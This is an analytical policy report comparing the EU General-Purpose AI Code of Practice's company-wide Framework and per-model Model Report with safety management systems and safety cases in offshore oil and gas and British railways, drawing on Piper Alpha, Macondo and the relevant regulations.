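# The EU AI Code's Framework and Model Reports compared with safety management systems and safety cases offshore and on the railways

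## Safety documents for an organisation and for a single system

Companies in offshore oil and gas and on the railways have long written two kinds of safety document. One describes how a company manages safety across everything it runs, so that a regulator can judge whether the company is able to control its risks. The other argues that a single oil platform or signalling system is safe enough to operate. The European Union has had a similar pair for artificial intelligence since 2025. Under the Safety and Security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a developer of the most advanced AI models adopts one company-wide Framework, which sets out how it assesses and reduces risk. It also writes a Model Report for each model, which explains why that model's risks are acceptable.

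A company can manage safety well and still run an unsafe platform, or manage it badly and make a well-designed platform unsafe. An oil company with well-trained crews, honest incident records and almost no maintenance backlog might buy an old platform where the sleeping quarters sit above the gas compressors. The wall between them withstands fire for thirty minutes, but a full evacuation takes fifty, so people could die in the first serious fire even if the company runs the platform impeccably. Another owner might take over a well-designed platform, with fire pumps sized for the worst credible fire, and halve the maintenance team. If nobody has started the pumps eighteen months later, the platform is no longer safe, even though the designers' calculations are still correct.

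A competent company would probably have noticed the wall, since good safety management is meant to find such things. But a regulator who examines only the management learns just that the company has a way of looking for hazards. To learn what the company found on this platform, and whether the remedy is enough, the regulator has to examine the platform. Judging the platform depends even more closely on judging the management, because it always involves assumptions about the operator. Any calculation that the pumps will control a fire, for example, assumes that somebody keeps them working.

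### The management system and the safety case

A *safety management system* is the organisation, responsibilities, procedures and resources by which a company controls safety. *Introduction to Safety Management System guidance*, from the British rail industry's safety and standards body, RSSB, defines it as a formal arrangement for managing, assuring and improving safety, and adds that it "is not a single document". The system is what people in the company do, and a manual only describes it. If an owner stops testing the fire pumps, the system has changed even if the manual still describes the tests.

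A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. "Structured" means that a reader can trace the main claim through smaller claims to the evidence for each. The argument applies only to that use and setting. If an operator has shown that a platform is safe for gas production with a crew of eighty, and then doubles the crew, it needs a new argument about the lifeboats even though the platform itself is unchanged.

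People in the field use "safety case" both for the argument and for the document that reports it, which causes some confusion. For example, an operator might claim that the crew can reach the lifeboats before smoke blocks the route. The evidence might be a computer model of the smoke and the times from several drills. The argument is the reasoning that connects this evidence to the claim, such as that the modelled fire is the worst one worth planning for and that people woken at night move about as fast as people who knew a drill was coming. The crew's safety depends on whether that reasoning is right, but a regulator reads the report, which can present a wrong argument neatly or summarise sound engineering poorly.

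Describing a process is also different from demonstrating a result. "We test every pump weekly" describes a process, whereas "These pumps deliver enough water to the compressor deck" states a result that the operator has to show is true. The description can be accurate and complete even if nobody has shown that the pumps deliver enough water. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, says the Framework's purpose is to "outline the systemic risk management processes and measures" that keep a developer's risks acceptable. The Model Report must go further and contain a detailed justification of why the developer found the model's risks acceptable, according to a summary by CSET (2025), a technology-policy think tank at Georgetown University. That looks much more like the content of a safety case, though requiring a justification does not ensure that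 it is a good one.

### Acceptance and verification

A regulator may simply file a document that a company sends it. *Acceptance* is a regulator's formal decision that the document is adequate, without which operation is unlawful. The EU's offshore safety law, *Directive 2013/30/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), defines acceptance of an installation's "report on major hazards", its name for the unit-level document, as a written communication from the authority to the operator or owner that the report meets the law's requirements "if implemented as set out therein". The authority is judging a plan, so its judgement holds only while the company carries the plan out. Under the same definition, acceptance transfers no responsibility for major hazards to the authority.

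A regulator can also accept a company's overall safety arrangements. Most British railway operators must hold a safety certificate or authorisation, which, according to RSSB, indicates that the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, has accepted the operator's safety management system.

The Code's chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires each Signatory (a developer that has signed the chapter) to give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, unredacted access to its Framework within five business days of confirming it. The developer confirms the Framework itself, and the measure on notification does not provide for the AI Office to make any decision about the Framework it receives.

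A company can call a risk "acceptable" without any regulator's involvement. *Acceptance criteria* are the test for judging whether a risk is acceptable, and the law may set them or leave them to the company. Offshore, *Directive 2013/30/EU* sets the test: a risk is acceptable once the time, cost or effort of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under the Code, each developer writes its own criteria and justifies them in its Framework. CSET sees some protection in fixing the criteria in advance, because the developer then cannot quietly adjust them to suit a release. Still, a statement in a Model Report that a risk is acceptable is the developer's own finding, based on its own criteria.

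An accepted report can also go out of date when there is a *material change*, meaning a change to the basis on which the authority accepted the original. The Directive's examples include physical modifications, new knowledge and changes in operational management. A reorganisation in an onshore office can therefore mean that a platform's report has to be revised, which is how the law deals with the neglected pumps.

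*Verification* is an examination, by an independent competent person, of whether safety-critical parts are suitable and stay in good condition. The verifier inspects valves, pumps and alarms, while the regulator decides on acceptance from a report. The Directive defines verification more formally as the "assessment and confirmation of the validity of particular written statements". Part of the operator's own organisation may do the work, provided that those who use the statements neither control nor influence that part. Verification does not relieve the operator or owner of responsibility.

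### What the AI Act requires

The Code rests on the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The relevant part of the Act applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Providers are roughly the developers that place a model on the EU market, and general-purpose models are those that can perform many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. Under the definition of *systemic risk* reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of these models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the businesses that build on the model.

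According to the law firm Steptoe, a model can enter the category in two ways. It may have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Or the Commission may designate it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. In July 2025 CSET placed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the category, so it included the leading commercial models from the start. Under Article 51, in the copy that DATUREX GmbH publishes, the Commission is to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

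*Article 55* of the Act gives the providers of these models four duties, on top of those that bind every provider of a general-purpose model:

- to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, which includes adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) and a record of that testing;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
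- to track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and to report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities;
- to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The Framework and the Model Report come from the Code and do not appear in that list. *Article 56* directs the AI Office to encourage codes of practice that help apply the Act. These should include measures and procedures for assessing and managing systemic risks, "including the documentation thereof". The Code's drafters chose to divide that documentation between one document for the company and another for the model. A provider that stays outside the Code still owes the four duties but has not committed to writing these two documents.

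### The legal effect of the Code

The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts and many interested parties, to help industry comply with the Act. The Commission released it on 10 July 2025. On 1 August, the Commission issued its opinion that the Code meets the Act's requirements, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025). The duties took effect the next day and the Commission's enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

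*Article 55* reserves the presumption of conformity for European harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and only as far as a standard covers the duty in question. Until a harmonised standard is published, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance, which is a weaker provision. CSET was therefore mistaken, even under the text of the time, when it wrote in July 2025 that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity", which it explained as an assumption by EU regulators that adherence demonstrates compliance. Samwald and colleagues, who drafted the Code, state in its objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

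The EU removed any remaining doubt when it amended the AI Act in July 2026. Recital 41 of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and confirms that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital explains a law and creates no rules, but this one agrees with the operative text. The same regulation removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, a binding measure that CSET had expected. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in the Act and publishes its assessment. Article 55 still refers to an "approved" code, presumably a leftover from the earlier procedure.

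A Signatory may use its adherence to the Code to show that it meets the four duties, but the Commission may still find that it does not. A provider that neither adheres to the Code nor complies with a harmonised standard must demonstrate other adequate means of compliance, which the Commission then assesses. The Commission promises Signatories less administrative burden and more legal certainty than other routes would give them. Under the Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for that part. The Commission's finding that the Code is adequate does not amount to acceptance of any developer's Framework or Model Report.

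### The regimes compared

If a Model Report serves the same purpose as a safety case, engineers' methods for building and criticising safety cases apply to it, and so do the known ways that safety cases fail. If it does not, readers who notice the resemblance may wrongly assume that the Report demonstrates safety or that a regulator has made a decision about it.

Safety cases are also used in other fields, including nuclear power and military aviation, but offshore and railway regulation are more useful for this comparison because they combine documents for an organisation and for a single system in different ways. Offshore law, which in Britain took its present shape after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, requires a management system and a safety case for the same installation, so it shows how the two depend on each other. British railway operators used to write safety cases but now hold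 certificates for their management systems, a rare example of a regime moving from one kind of document to the other. Safety cases are still used for railway signalling and similar technical systems. These products, which may contain a great deal of software, are closer to an AI model than a steel platform is. This report compares both industries' practices with the Code and with the documents AI companies have produced since 2025, which may differ from what the Code's drafters intended.

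## The EU Code: one Framework per company, one Report per model

The Code's Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, has ten commitments, each with numbered measures, and four appendices with further detail. Commitment 1 covers the Framework, Commitment 7 the Model Report, and Commitment 4 the acceptance criteria that link them. The term "safety case" does not appear in the final text.

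In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still carried the chapter of 10 July 2025 without amendment, but guidance has begun to build up around it. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of Signatories that is meant to keep their application of the Code consistent. In October the Commission also published a legal analysis of Commitment 8, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The guidance carries some weight, since Signatories accept in the recitals that they should read the chapter "in conjunction and in accordance with" any guidance the AI Office gives on the AI Act. The drafters had asked for guidance and also for regular reviews, perhaps every two years, in a statement at the head of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text.

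### What goes into the Framework

Under Measure 1.1, a developer gives a high-level description of the processes and measures it uses, or plans to use, to assess and mitigate systemic risk across its models. Among other things, it must also set out and justify *trigger points*, at which it will run lighter tests between full assessments. These can depend on time, the stage of development, the number of users or the computing power used for training. For example, a developer might run automated hacking tests each time that computing power doubles.

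The acceptance criteria matter most. For each systemic risk, the developer defines *tiers*, levels of risk expressed in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. For instance, a developer could define a cyber tier as the ability to break into a simulated company network without human help in at least 50 per cent of a fixed set of exercises. The developer may use other criteria where tiers do not suit a risk, except for the four risks that every Signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

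The developer describes, at a high level, the mitigations it would need once a model reaches each tier. It also forecasts when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far, and explains the assumptions behind the forecast. Comparing the two can show that a plan will not work, for example if the developer expects to reach a tier in six months but the security it has promised for that tier takes a year to build.

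In the remaining items, the developer states who is responsible for managing systemic risk, how it will update the Framework, and whether and by what process outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to go ahead with a model. A developer that gives outsiders no such influence can say so.

A Framework counts as "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require. The developer must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model in the systemic-risk category, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. Two weeks before a launch, a developer will usually know most of the model's test results. The protection that CSET saw in fixing the criteria in advance is therefore fairly weak for a company's first Framework, because the company could write the criteria after seeing those results.

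### Keeping the Framework up to date

Measure 1.2 commits the developer to doing what the Framework describes. Between launches, the developer runs the lighter tests, watches how people use the model, and follows up serious incidents. Before placing a model on the market, and again after certain changes, it carries out a full assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds mitigations and repeats the assessment.

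Under Measure 1.3, the developer must also assess the Framework every 12 months, counting from the date it placed the model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined the Framework's adequacy or the developer's adherence to it. To assess adequacy, the developer considers whether the processes suit its models now and will suit them over the next 12 months. To assess adherence, it records every instance in which it did not follow the Framework since the last assessment, with the reasons, and plans how to fix anything that might lead to further lapses.

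That record would be very useful to a regulator, but Measure 1.4 requires the developer to send the AI Office only the Framework and its updates. If an assessment leads to an update, the changelog has to explain how and why the Framework changed, so it may include some of the findings. A developer that found it had skipped a required test, but decided that the Framework needed no change, would not have to send anything. Under Measure 10.1, Signatories keep track of their processes and key decisions so that they can show their adherence on request. This probably covers the assessment, but the AI Office would have to know to ask for it.

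### Responsibilities, resources and risk culture

Commitment 8 concerns the people who carry all this out. Measure 8.1 names four responsibilities and describes one way to assign them in a large company:

- *Oversight* goes to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- *Ownership* of the risks goes to the executives who run the research or products that create them, and who pass parts of the job down to their managers.
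- *Support and monitoring* goes to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run those businesses.
- *Assurance* goes to someone like the head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the processes are adequate, with outside help "as appropriate".

A developer that follows this arrangement is presumed to satisfy the measure, though other arrangements are possible. The European Commission considers this the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarification, and its analysis includes a detailed checklist.

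Measure 8.2 covers resources: staff, money, access to information, and computing power. Computing power matters because safety tests need the same chips as research and paying customers. Under Measure 8.3, the developer promotes a "healthy risk culture". Its examples include leaders who explain the Framework to staff, anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities.

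The allocation of responsibilities is the only one of these subjects that Measure 1.1 expressly requires in the Framework. Resources and culture probably belong there too, because the developer has to describe its mitigations in general and the glossary counts Commitment 8 as a kind of mitigation, but a sentence or two on each would be enough. The Framework may name the risk committee without showing the AI Office whether that committee has ever delayed a launch.

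### What goes into a Model Report

The Model Report contains far more evidence. Under Measure 7.1, the developer describes the model's design, training, abilities and uses, the principles the model is supposed to follow, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before any user input). Under Measure 7.3, the developer supplies the results of all relevant evaluations and explains how it ran and scored them, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each. It also compares the risks with and without mitigations, describes the limitations of its safety measures, and outlines how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.

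Measure 7.4 adds any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers. Measure 7.5 concerns developments that could change the risks more widely, such as a new design that makes models much cheaper to train, or reasoning that is harder for humans to read.

Measure 7.2, "Reasons for proceeding", is the heart of the document. It has three parts:

1. The developer gives a detailed justification for why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used.
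2. It states the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.
3. It describes how it decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators or other external actors influenced the decision.

The measure does not prescribe a form for the justification, so a developer may set out claims with evidence for each or write a few pages of continuous prose. *Safety margins* allow for the possibility that testers missed some of what a model can do, that people will find ways round its safeguards, or that the model will improve after the assessment. If a developer estimates that its testers could have missed 10 percentage points of ability, it should treat a model that scores 45 per cent in the network exercises as having reached the 50 per cent tier.

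The second part of Measure 7.2 is perhaps the most useful to a critical reader. For example, a developer that relies on a filter to block requests for help with hacking might state that its justification fails if somebody publishes a reliable way round the filter. The reader then knows what the argument depends on, and the developer has committed to reopening it if this happens. But the condition has to be specific, because "if new information emerges" would cover almost anything and nobody could tell when it had been met.

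Under Measure 4.2, which governs the decision in the third part, a developer may proceed only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. The rule applies to developing and using a model as well as to selling it. If the risks are unacceptable, or the developer can foresee that they soon will be, it must add mitigations and repeat the assessment before going further. It may also need to hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This duty is firm, but it depends entirely on the developer's own finding about whether the risks are acceptable.

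### When the AI Office receives it

The developer must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, and may redact only what national security law requires. The AI Office can therefore receive the Report on launch day, with no period set aside to read it beforehand.

Under Measure 7.7, a developer may delay the full Model Report by up to 15 business days, about three weeks, if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, the developer sends an interim version with the material from Measures 7.2 and 7.5. The AI Office therefore has the developer's reasons for proceeding from the start, but may not get the full evaluation results and the outside evaluators' reports until people have been using the model for weeks.

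"One Report per model" is also only roughly right. A developer may write a single Model Report for several models if a reader could not understand the risk assessment of one without reference to another, as might be the case for a large model and a smaller one trained on its answers. The glossary treats many versions of a model as one model, including versions with different tools or safeguards. When assessing risk, the developer has to consider all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced version with few or no safeguards, even if no customer can use it.

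### How the two documents divide the argument

Measure 4.1 requires the developer to explain in the Framework how its criteria ensure that risks are acceptable. The Model Report then applies the criteria to a model. Put together, the argument looks like this:

- Premise 1, from the Framework: any model that meets these criteria, with the safety margin, has acceptable systemic risk.
- Premise 2, from the Model Report: this model meets the criteria, with the safety margin.
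- Conclusion: this model's systemic risk is acceptable.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and nearly all the testing in the Model Report goes to support Premise 2.

Suppose that a Framework treats cyber risk as acceptable if a model stays at least 10 points below the 50 per cent tier, and that a new model breaks into the simulated network in 20 per cent of the exercises. Premise 2 is then true. But the exercises measure what the model does without help, and a moderately skilled criminal who plans the attack and leaves only the tedious parts to the model might succeed much more often. The risk could then be unacceptable even though every score in the Model Report is correct. Running the exercises again would not reveal the mistake, which is in the Framework's rule.

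Premise 1 is also the harder one to support, because it covers every model the developer may judge by these criteria, including models with abilities nobody has seen yet. It has to cover the overall risk as well as each separate risk, so the developer needs some reason to think that several risks, each just inside its limit, are acceptable together.

The Code's division between the two documents is less neat than this. Measure 7.2 calls for a justification of the conclusion, and a careful developer would use the Model Report to reconsider whether the general rule suits this model. But Commitment 7 also allows developers to refer to information they have already given the AI Office. A developer can therefore cite its Framework for Premise 1 and devote the Model Report to Premise 2.

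### Who checks the first premise

The company's management approves the Framework, its internal auditors report on whether the processes are adequate, and the company periodically assesses this itself. Outside auditors take part only "as appropriate". The Code requires outside evaluators for many models, but they test the models, so their work is mostly relevant to Premise 2.

Under the Code, the AI Office makes no decision about the criteria, but it has powers under the AI Act. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it can demand documents and information under Article 91 and, if those are insufficient, evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission can also fine developers, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes.

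The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq. Some concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). So the office is prepared to investigate beyond the documents, although incidents are more likely to draw its attention than a weak rule that has not yet led to harm.

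There is one sign that the AI Office also takes an interest in the rules. Some developers' criteria have contained *marginal-risk clauses*, which let a developer relax its safeguards because comparable models are already available elsewhere. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office told the Signatories' taskforce on 17 July 2026 that such clauses should apply only in exceptional circumstances and under strict conditions on evidence and procedure. This guides all Signatories on what Premise 1 may contain, but it falls far short of a decision that one company's criteria are good enough.

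Comparing companies could reveal an unusually lenient tier, but their evaluations may be hard to compare. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds this problem in evaluations of biological risks, where developers use different methods, baselines and formats. GovAI attributes this to the considerable discretion that the current requirements leave developers. The public sees less than the AI Office does, because under Measure 10.2 developers publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and may remove commercially sensitive material.

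The AI Office also needs enough experts to do the checking. In their July 2025 statement, the drafters called for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, so a unit of that size could give each Framework serious attention. But they warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years.

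### Outside evaluators and "similarly safe" models

Premise 2 gets more outside scrutiny. Under Appendix 3.5, both the developer's own staff and qualified independent evaluators must test the model. The independent evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and they need adequate access, information and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In late 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop sought expert advice for the AI Office on "embedded" evaluations, which suggests that the Office may want evaluators to work more closely with developers.

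A developer may go ahead without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint anyone suitable. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The second is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one.

For that comparison, Appendix 2 requires a *safe reference model*. This can be a model that was on the market before the Code was published, or one that has been fully assessed and found acceptable, and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. The developer must know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model qualifies for a given risk if the developer foresees no materially different way for harm to occur, the model scores no higher on relevant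 lightweight benchmarks, and it has no known differences that could materially increase the risk. The developer must allow a margin for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge.

A developer that succeeds with this argument does not have to use outside evaluators or give independent researchers free access to the model after launch. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer also does not have to make the six-monthly updates or publish a summary of the Model Report.

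This is sensible for a minor new version, since repeating every test would add little information. But the conclusion depends on the reference model, and a model from before July 2025 can serve as one even if nobody has shown under the Code that its risks are acceptable. A model that went through the full process is a better reference, although even then the AI Office only needs to have received its Model Report. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

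### A worked example: a new tool and more computing power

Suppose a developer placed one of its most capable models on the EU market on 1 September 2026 and gave the AI Office the Model Report the same day. The model succeeded in 20 per cent of the network exercises; the tier was set at 50 per cent, with a margin of 10 points. The developer listed the conditions that would invalidate its justification, including access to any tool that lets the model operate a computer.

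On 2 November the developer decides to add such a tool, one that lets the model click and type in ordinary programs. The developer will also increase the *inference compute*, the processing power the model uses on each request. It plans to release both changes on 1 February 2027.

Under Measure 7.6, the Model Report needs an update if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The measure gives new tools and increased inference compute as examples of how a model's abilities can change materially. A trivial increase in compute would not count, but this increase, together with computer use, clearly does. The measure also covers future changes, so the developer should start work on the update in November.

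For the new assessment, the developer repeats the full process, though it can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. It adds scenarios in which the model logs in to a company's systems and acts there. It also needs to recheck some results that seem unrelated to the tool, because more inference compute might improve the model's answers about biology. The upgraded model can hardly count as similarly safe, so the developer brings back its outside evaluators on 16 November and gives them 20 business days, until 11 December. They test the model with the tool switched on, because Appendix 3.2 requires evaluations to match how people will use the model.

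The model now succeeds in 45 per cent of the exercises. That is below the tier but inside the safety margin, so the developer has to treat the tier as reached and cannot release the upgrade as planned. Following its Framework, it restricts the tool to customers whose identity it has checked and adds a filter for hacking requests. It then repeats the assessment from 4 to 15 January, with testers trying to defeat the filter, and on 20 January it finds the risks acceptable.

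The developer revises the Model Report, adds a changelog and confirms the new version on 27 January. Because it chose to make this change, it must finish both the assessment and the update before the release on 1 February. It must then give the AI Office access within five business days of confirmation, by 3 February, which is two days after customers get the tool. The developer can use the delay of up to 15 business days for updates too. If those 15 days run from the ordinary deadline, the AI Office might not have the full document until 24 February, although the developer would have to send the interim version without delay.

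For its most capable models, a developer provides an updated Model Report at least every six months, so an update would have been due by 1 March. The February update meets that deadline, and the next is due in early August. The developer can skip the August update if the model has not changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month.

The timing would be different if an outside company had built the computer-use tool and connected it to the model. The developer might learn of this only by monitoring how people use the model. The developer would then have to update the Model Report within "a reasonable amount of time". Meanwhile, the model would stay on the market unless the developer decided to restrict or withdraw it. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office discussed monitoring of model use with Signatories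 in July 2026.

The upgrade may also require an early assessment of the Framework, well before the annual one due by 1 September 2027, because Measure 1.3 lists a material change in one model's abilities among the grounds for this. The network exercises date from when the model could only type commands. Now that it can use a finance department's payment software, it might do serious damage without breaking into anything, and a tier based on break-ins would miss this. If the developer concludes this, it must rewrite the tier and send the AI Office the new Framework within five business days of confirming it. The developer would also have to update the Model Report again, because the justification it finished in January relied on the old tier.

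## Offshore oil and gas: the company's management system and the installation's safety case

The developer in that example decides for itself whether its Framework and Model Report are good enough. An oil company in British waters, however, cannot operate an installation until a regulator has accepted its safety case, which must show that both the company's management and the platform's equipment are adequate. These rules were introduced after the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, the worst offshore accident up to that time.

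### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was a North Sea production platform run by the oil company Occidental. On 6 July 1988 an explosion in its gas compression module set off a series of fires that destroyed the platform, and 167 men died. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. On 12 November 1990 the energy secretary, John Wakeham, told the House of Commons the inquiry had found that many of the dead were in the accommodation, and that far fewer might have died if somebody had told the men there to get out by any means they could (Hansard, 1990).

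Some of the failures concerned the platform itself. Occidental's management had received reports that a large fire would be "almost impossible to fight", according to The Press and Journal's coverage of a 2018 speech by Lord Cullen. Management had rejected as impractical both fireproofing for the structure and seabed valves that could isolate the pipelines.

Other failures concerned the way people worked. A *permit to work* is a written authorisation for a risky job, which also lets other people know what equipment is out of action. Lord Cullen told a conference in 2013 that Occidental's permit system was inadequate, that staff habitually departed from it, and that there was no clear procedure for shift handovers. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Fire and fury*, he had expected the inquiry to be about hardware but found that every part of it involved the management of safety. The permit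 system had also failed in an earlier accident, for which Occidental was prosecuted and fined.

The Department of Energy inspected the platform regularly and found several deficiencies, but Lord Cullen criticised it for paying too little attention to whether Occidental was managing safety properly. An inspector can have a faulty permit corrected, but another will soon appear if nobody in the company checks permits.

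### What Lord Cullen asked for

The report made 106 recommendations. The first was that the law should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation (quoted in Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). The case would cover the company's safety management system, the control of major hazards, and the means of sheltering and evacuating people in an emergency. A new installation could not start work until the regulator had accepted its case. Lord Cullen also wanted operators to update the case at regular intervals and after any significant change (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990).

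In paragraph 21.56 of his report, he said the safety case should set out the company's safety objectives, the system for achieving them, the performance standards it expects, and how it checks that people meet them. He put this demonstration inside each platform's safety case, rather than in one separate description of the company's management, so the company has to connect its general arrangements to a particular place. For example, a company might have an excellent maintenance procedure that says a "responsible engineer" tests the fire pumps, but nobody on one of its platforms may hold that post.

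Lord Cullen wanted operators, not the regulator, to manage safety. In a later debate (Hansard, 1991), Wakeham described the division of work in Cullen's report: operators analyse their hazards, put controls in place and monitor their own performance, while the regulator probes the analysis, audits the monitoring and tests the results. The new regulations would mostly set goals and let companies choose how to meet them. Wakeham argued that installations varied too much for anyone to write detailed rules for every situation, and that such rules would hinder better technology.

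### The 1992 regulations

The government accepted all of this and moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The first safety case regulations, made in November 1992, took effect on 31 May 1993. Companies had until 30 November 1993 to submit cases for their existing installations, and all 216 arrived by the deadline, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). HSE then had two years to assess them. After 30 November 1995, it was unlawful to operate an installation without an accepted case.

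This required a much larger regulator. HSE's new offshore division started with about 100 staff in April 1991, had 226 a year later, and aimed for about 400 by April 1994, according to *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992). Barrell, who ran the division, gave its budget as £13 million for 1990/91, rising to £35 million for 1994/95.

Barrell also explained why the regulator should have to accept the case and not just receive it. Operators of hazardous chemical plants onshore already sent HSE safety reports, but these only had to give certain information, whereas an offshore safety case has to demonstrate that the arrangements are adequate. Barrell thought it would be inconsistent for a regulator to demand a demonstration and then not say whether it had succeeded. He added that offshore workers need the extra assurance because they are isolated and an accident can escalate quickly.

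I think the first argument is good, but it does not prove that formal acceptance should be required whenever a regulator asks for a justification. Acceptance is worth having only if the regulator can tell a good case from a bad one. A regulator without enough experts might accept weak cases, and companies could then cite that acceptance when somebody questioned their safety.

### Macondo and the European directive

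In April 2010 a blowout at the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killed 11 people. BP was in charge of the well, but the rig belonged to Transocean, a drilling contractor. This arrangement is common in drilling, and it requires two companies' management systems to work together in one place. If each company's procedures left it to the other to decide whether to stop work after an unexpected pressure reading, both systems might still look adequate to somebody who read them separately.

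The European Union responded to the accident with Directive 2013/30/EU, as Thompson and Taylor note. The Directive requires two company-level documents: a corporate major accident prevention policy and a description of the safety and environmental management system. Britain continued to call the Directive's report on major hazards a safety case.

Britain implemented most of this through *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, which remain in force after Brexit. According to HSE's guidance page, they apply to the sea around Great Britain, while the 2005 regulations still cover estuaries and other internal waters. For oil and gas, HSE and the Secretary of State act jointly as the "competent authority", which makes the decisions described below.

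Several provisions of the British regulations deal with work that involves more than one company. A safety case must show that the duty holder (the operator of a production platform, or the owner of a mobile rig) manages its contractors satisfactorily. If two installations will work together in a way that could affect the risk on either, the duty holders must notify the authority at least 21 days beforehand. A platform's safety case must summarise how the companies would coordinate their management systems in such an operation. The company in charge of a well must also notify the authority before it drills, and cannot start if the authority objects.

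### The company-level documents

Under regulation 7, a duty holder must write a policy that sets out its overall aims and arrangements for controlling the risk of a major accident. The policy must cover the duty holder's installations outside the EU as well as those in British waters. The duty holder must carry out the policy throughout its offshore operations and monitor whether it works.

The schedules to the 2015 Regulations list what the policy must address. The first item is the company directors' responsibility for ensuring, "on a continuous basis", that the policy is suitable and operating as intended. Others include the competence of staff at all levels, rewards for desired behaviour, and how thoroughly the company audits its processes. When preparing the policy, the company must also consider the need to prevent manipulation of safety data, to protect whistleblowers, and to avoid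 relying on any one barrier to hold back dangerous substances, so that no single failure could cause a major accident.

Regulation 8 requires a document describing the safety and environmental management system, which puts the policy into practice. The system must be part of the company's overall management. It must cover, among other subjects, the identification of major hazards, emergency planning, audits and *management of change*, which means checking how a proposed alteration would affect safety before making it.

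The duty holder puts a copy of the policy in each safety case, together with an adequate description of the management system and the parts of it relevant to that installation. The regulations do not provide for the authority to accept the policy or the management system document on its own, so it judges the company's management as part of its decision about a platform. An operator with ten platforms would normally describe the same management system in ten safety cases. This is repetitive, but it gives the authority ten chances to ask whether the system works on a particular platform.

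The company as a whole is also checked. The holder of the licence to extract the oil must ensure that any operator it appoints can do the job. If the authority decides that an operator can no longer meet its legal duties, the authority must immediately tell the body that issues licences.

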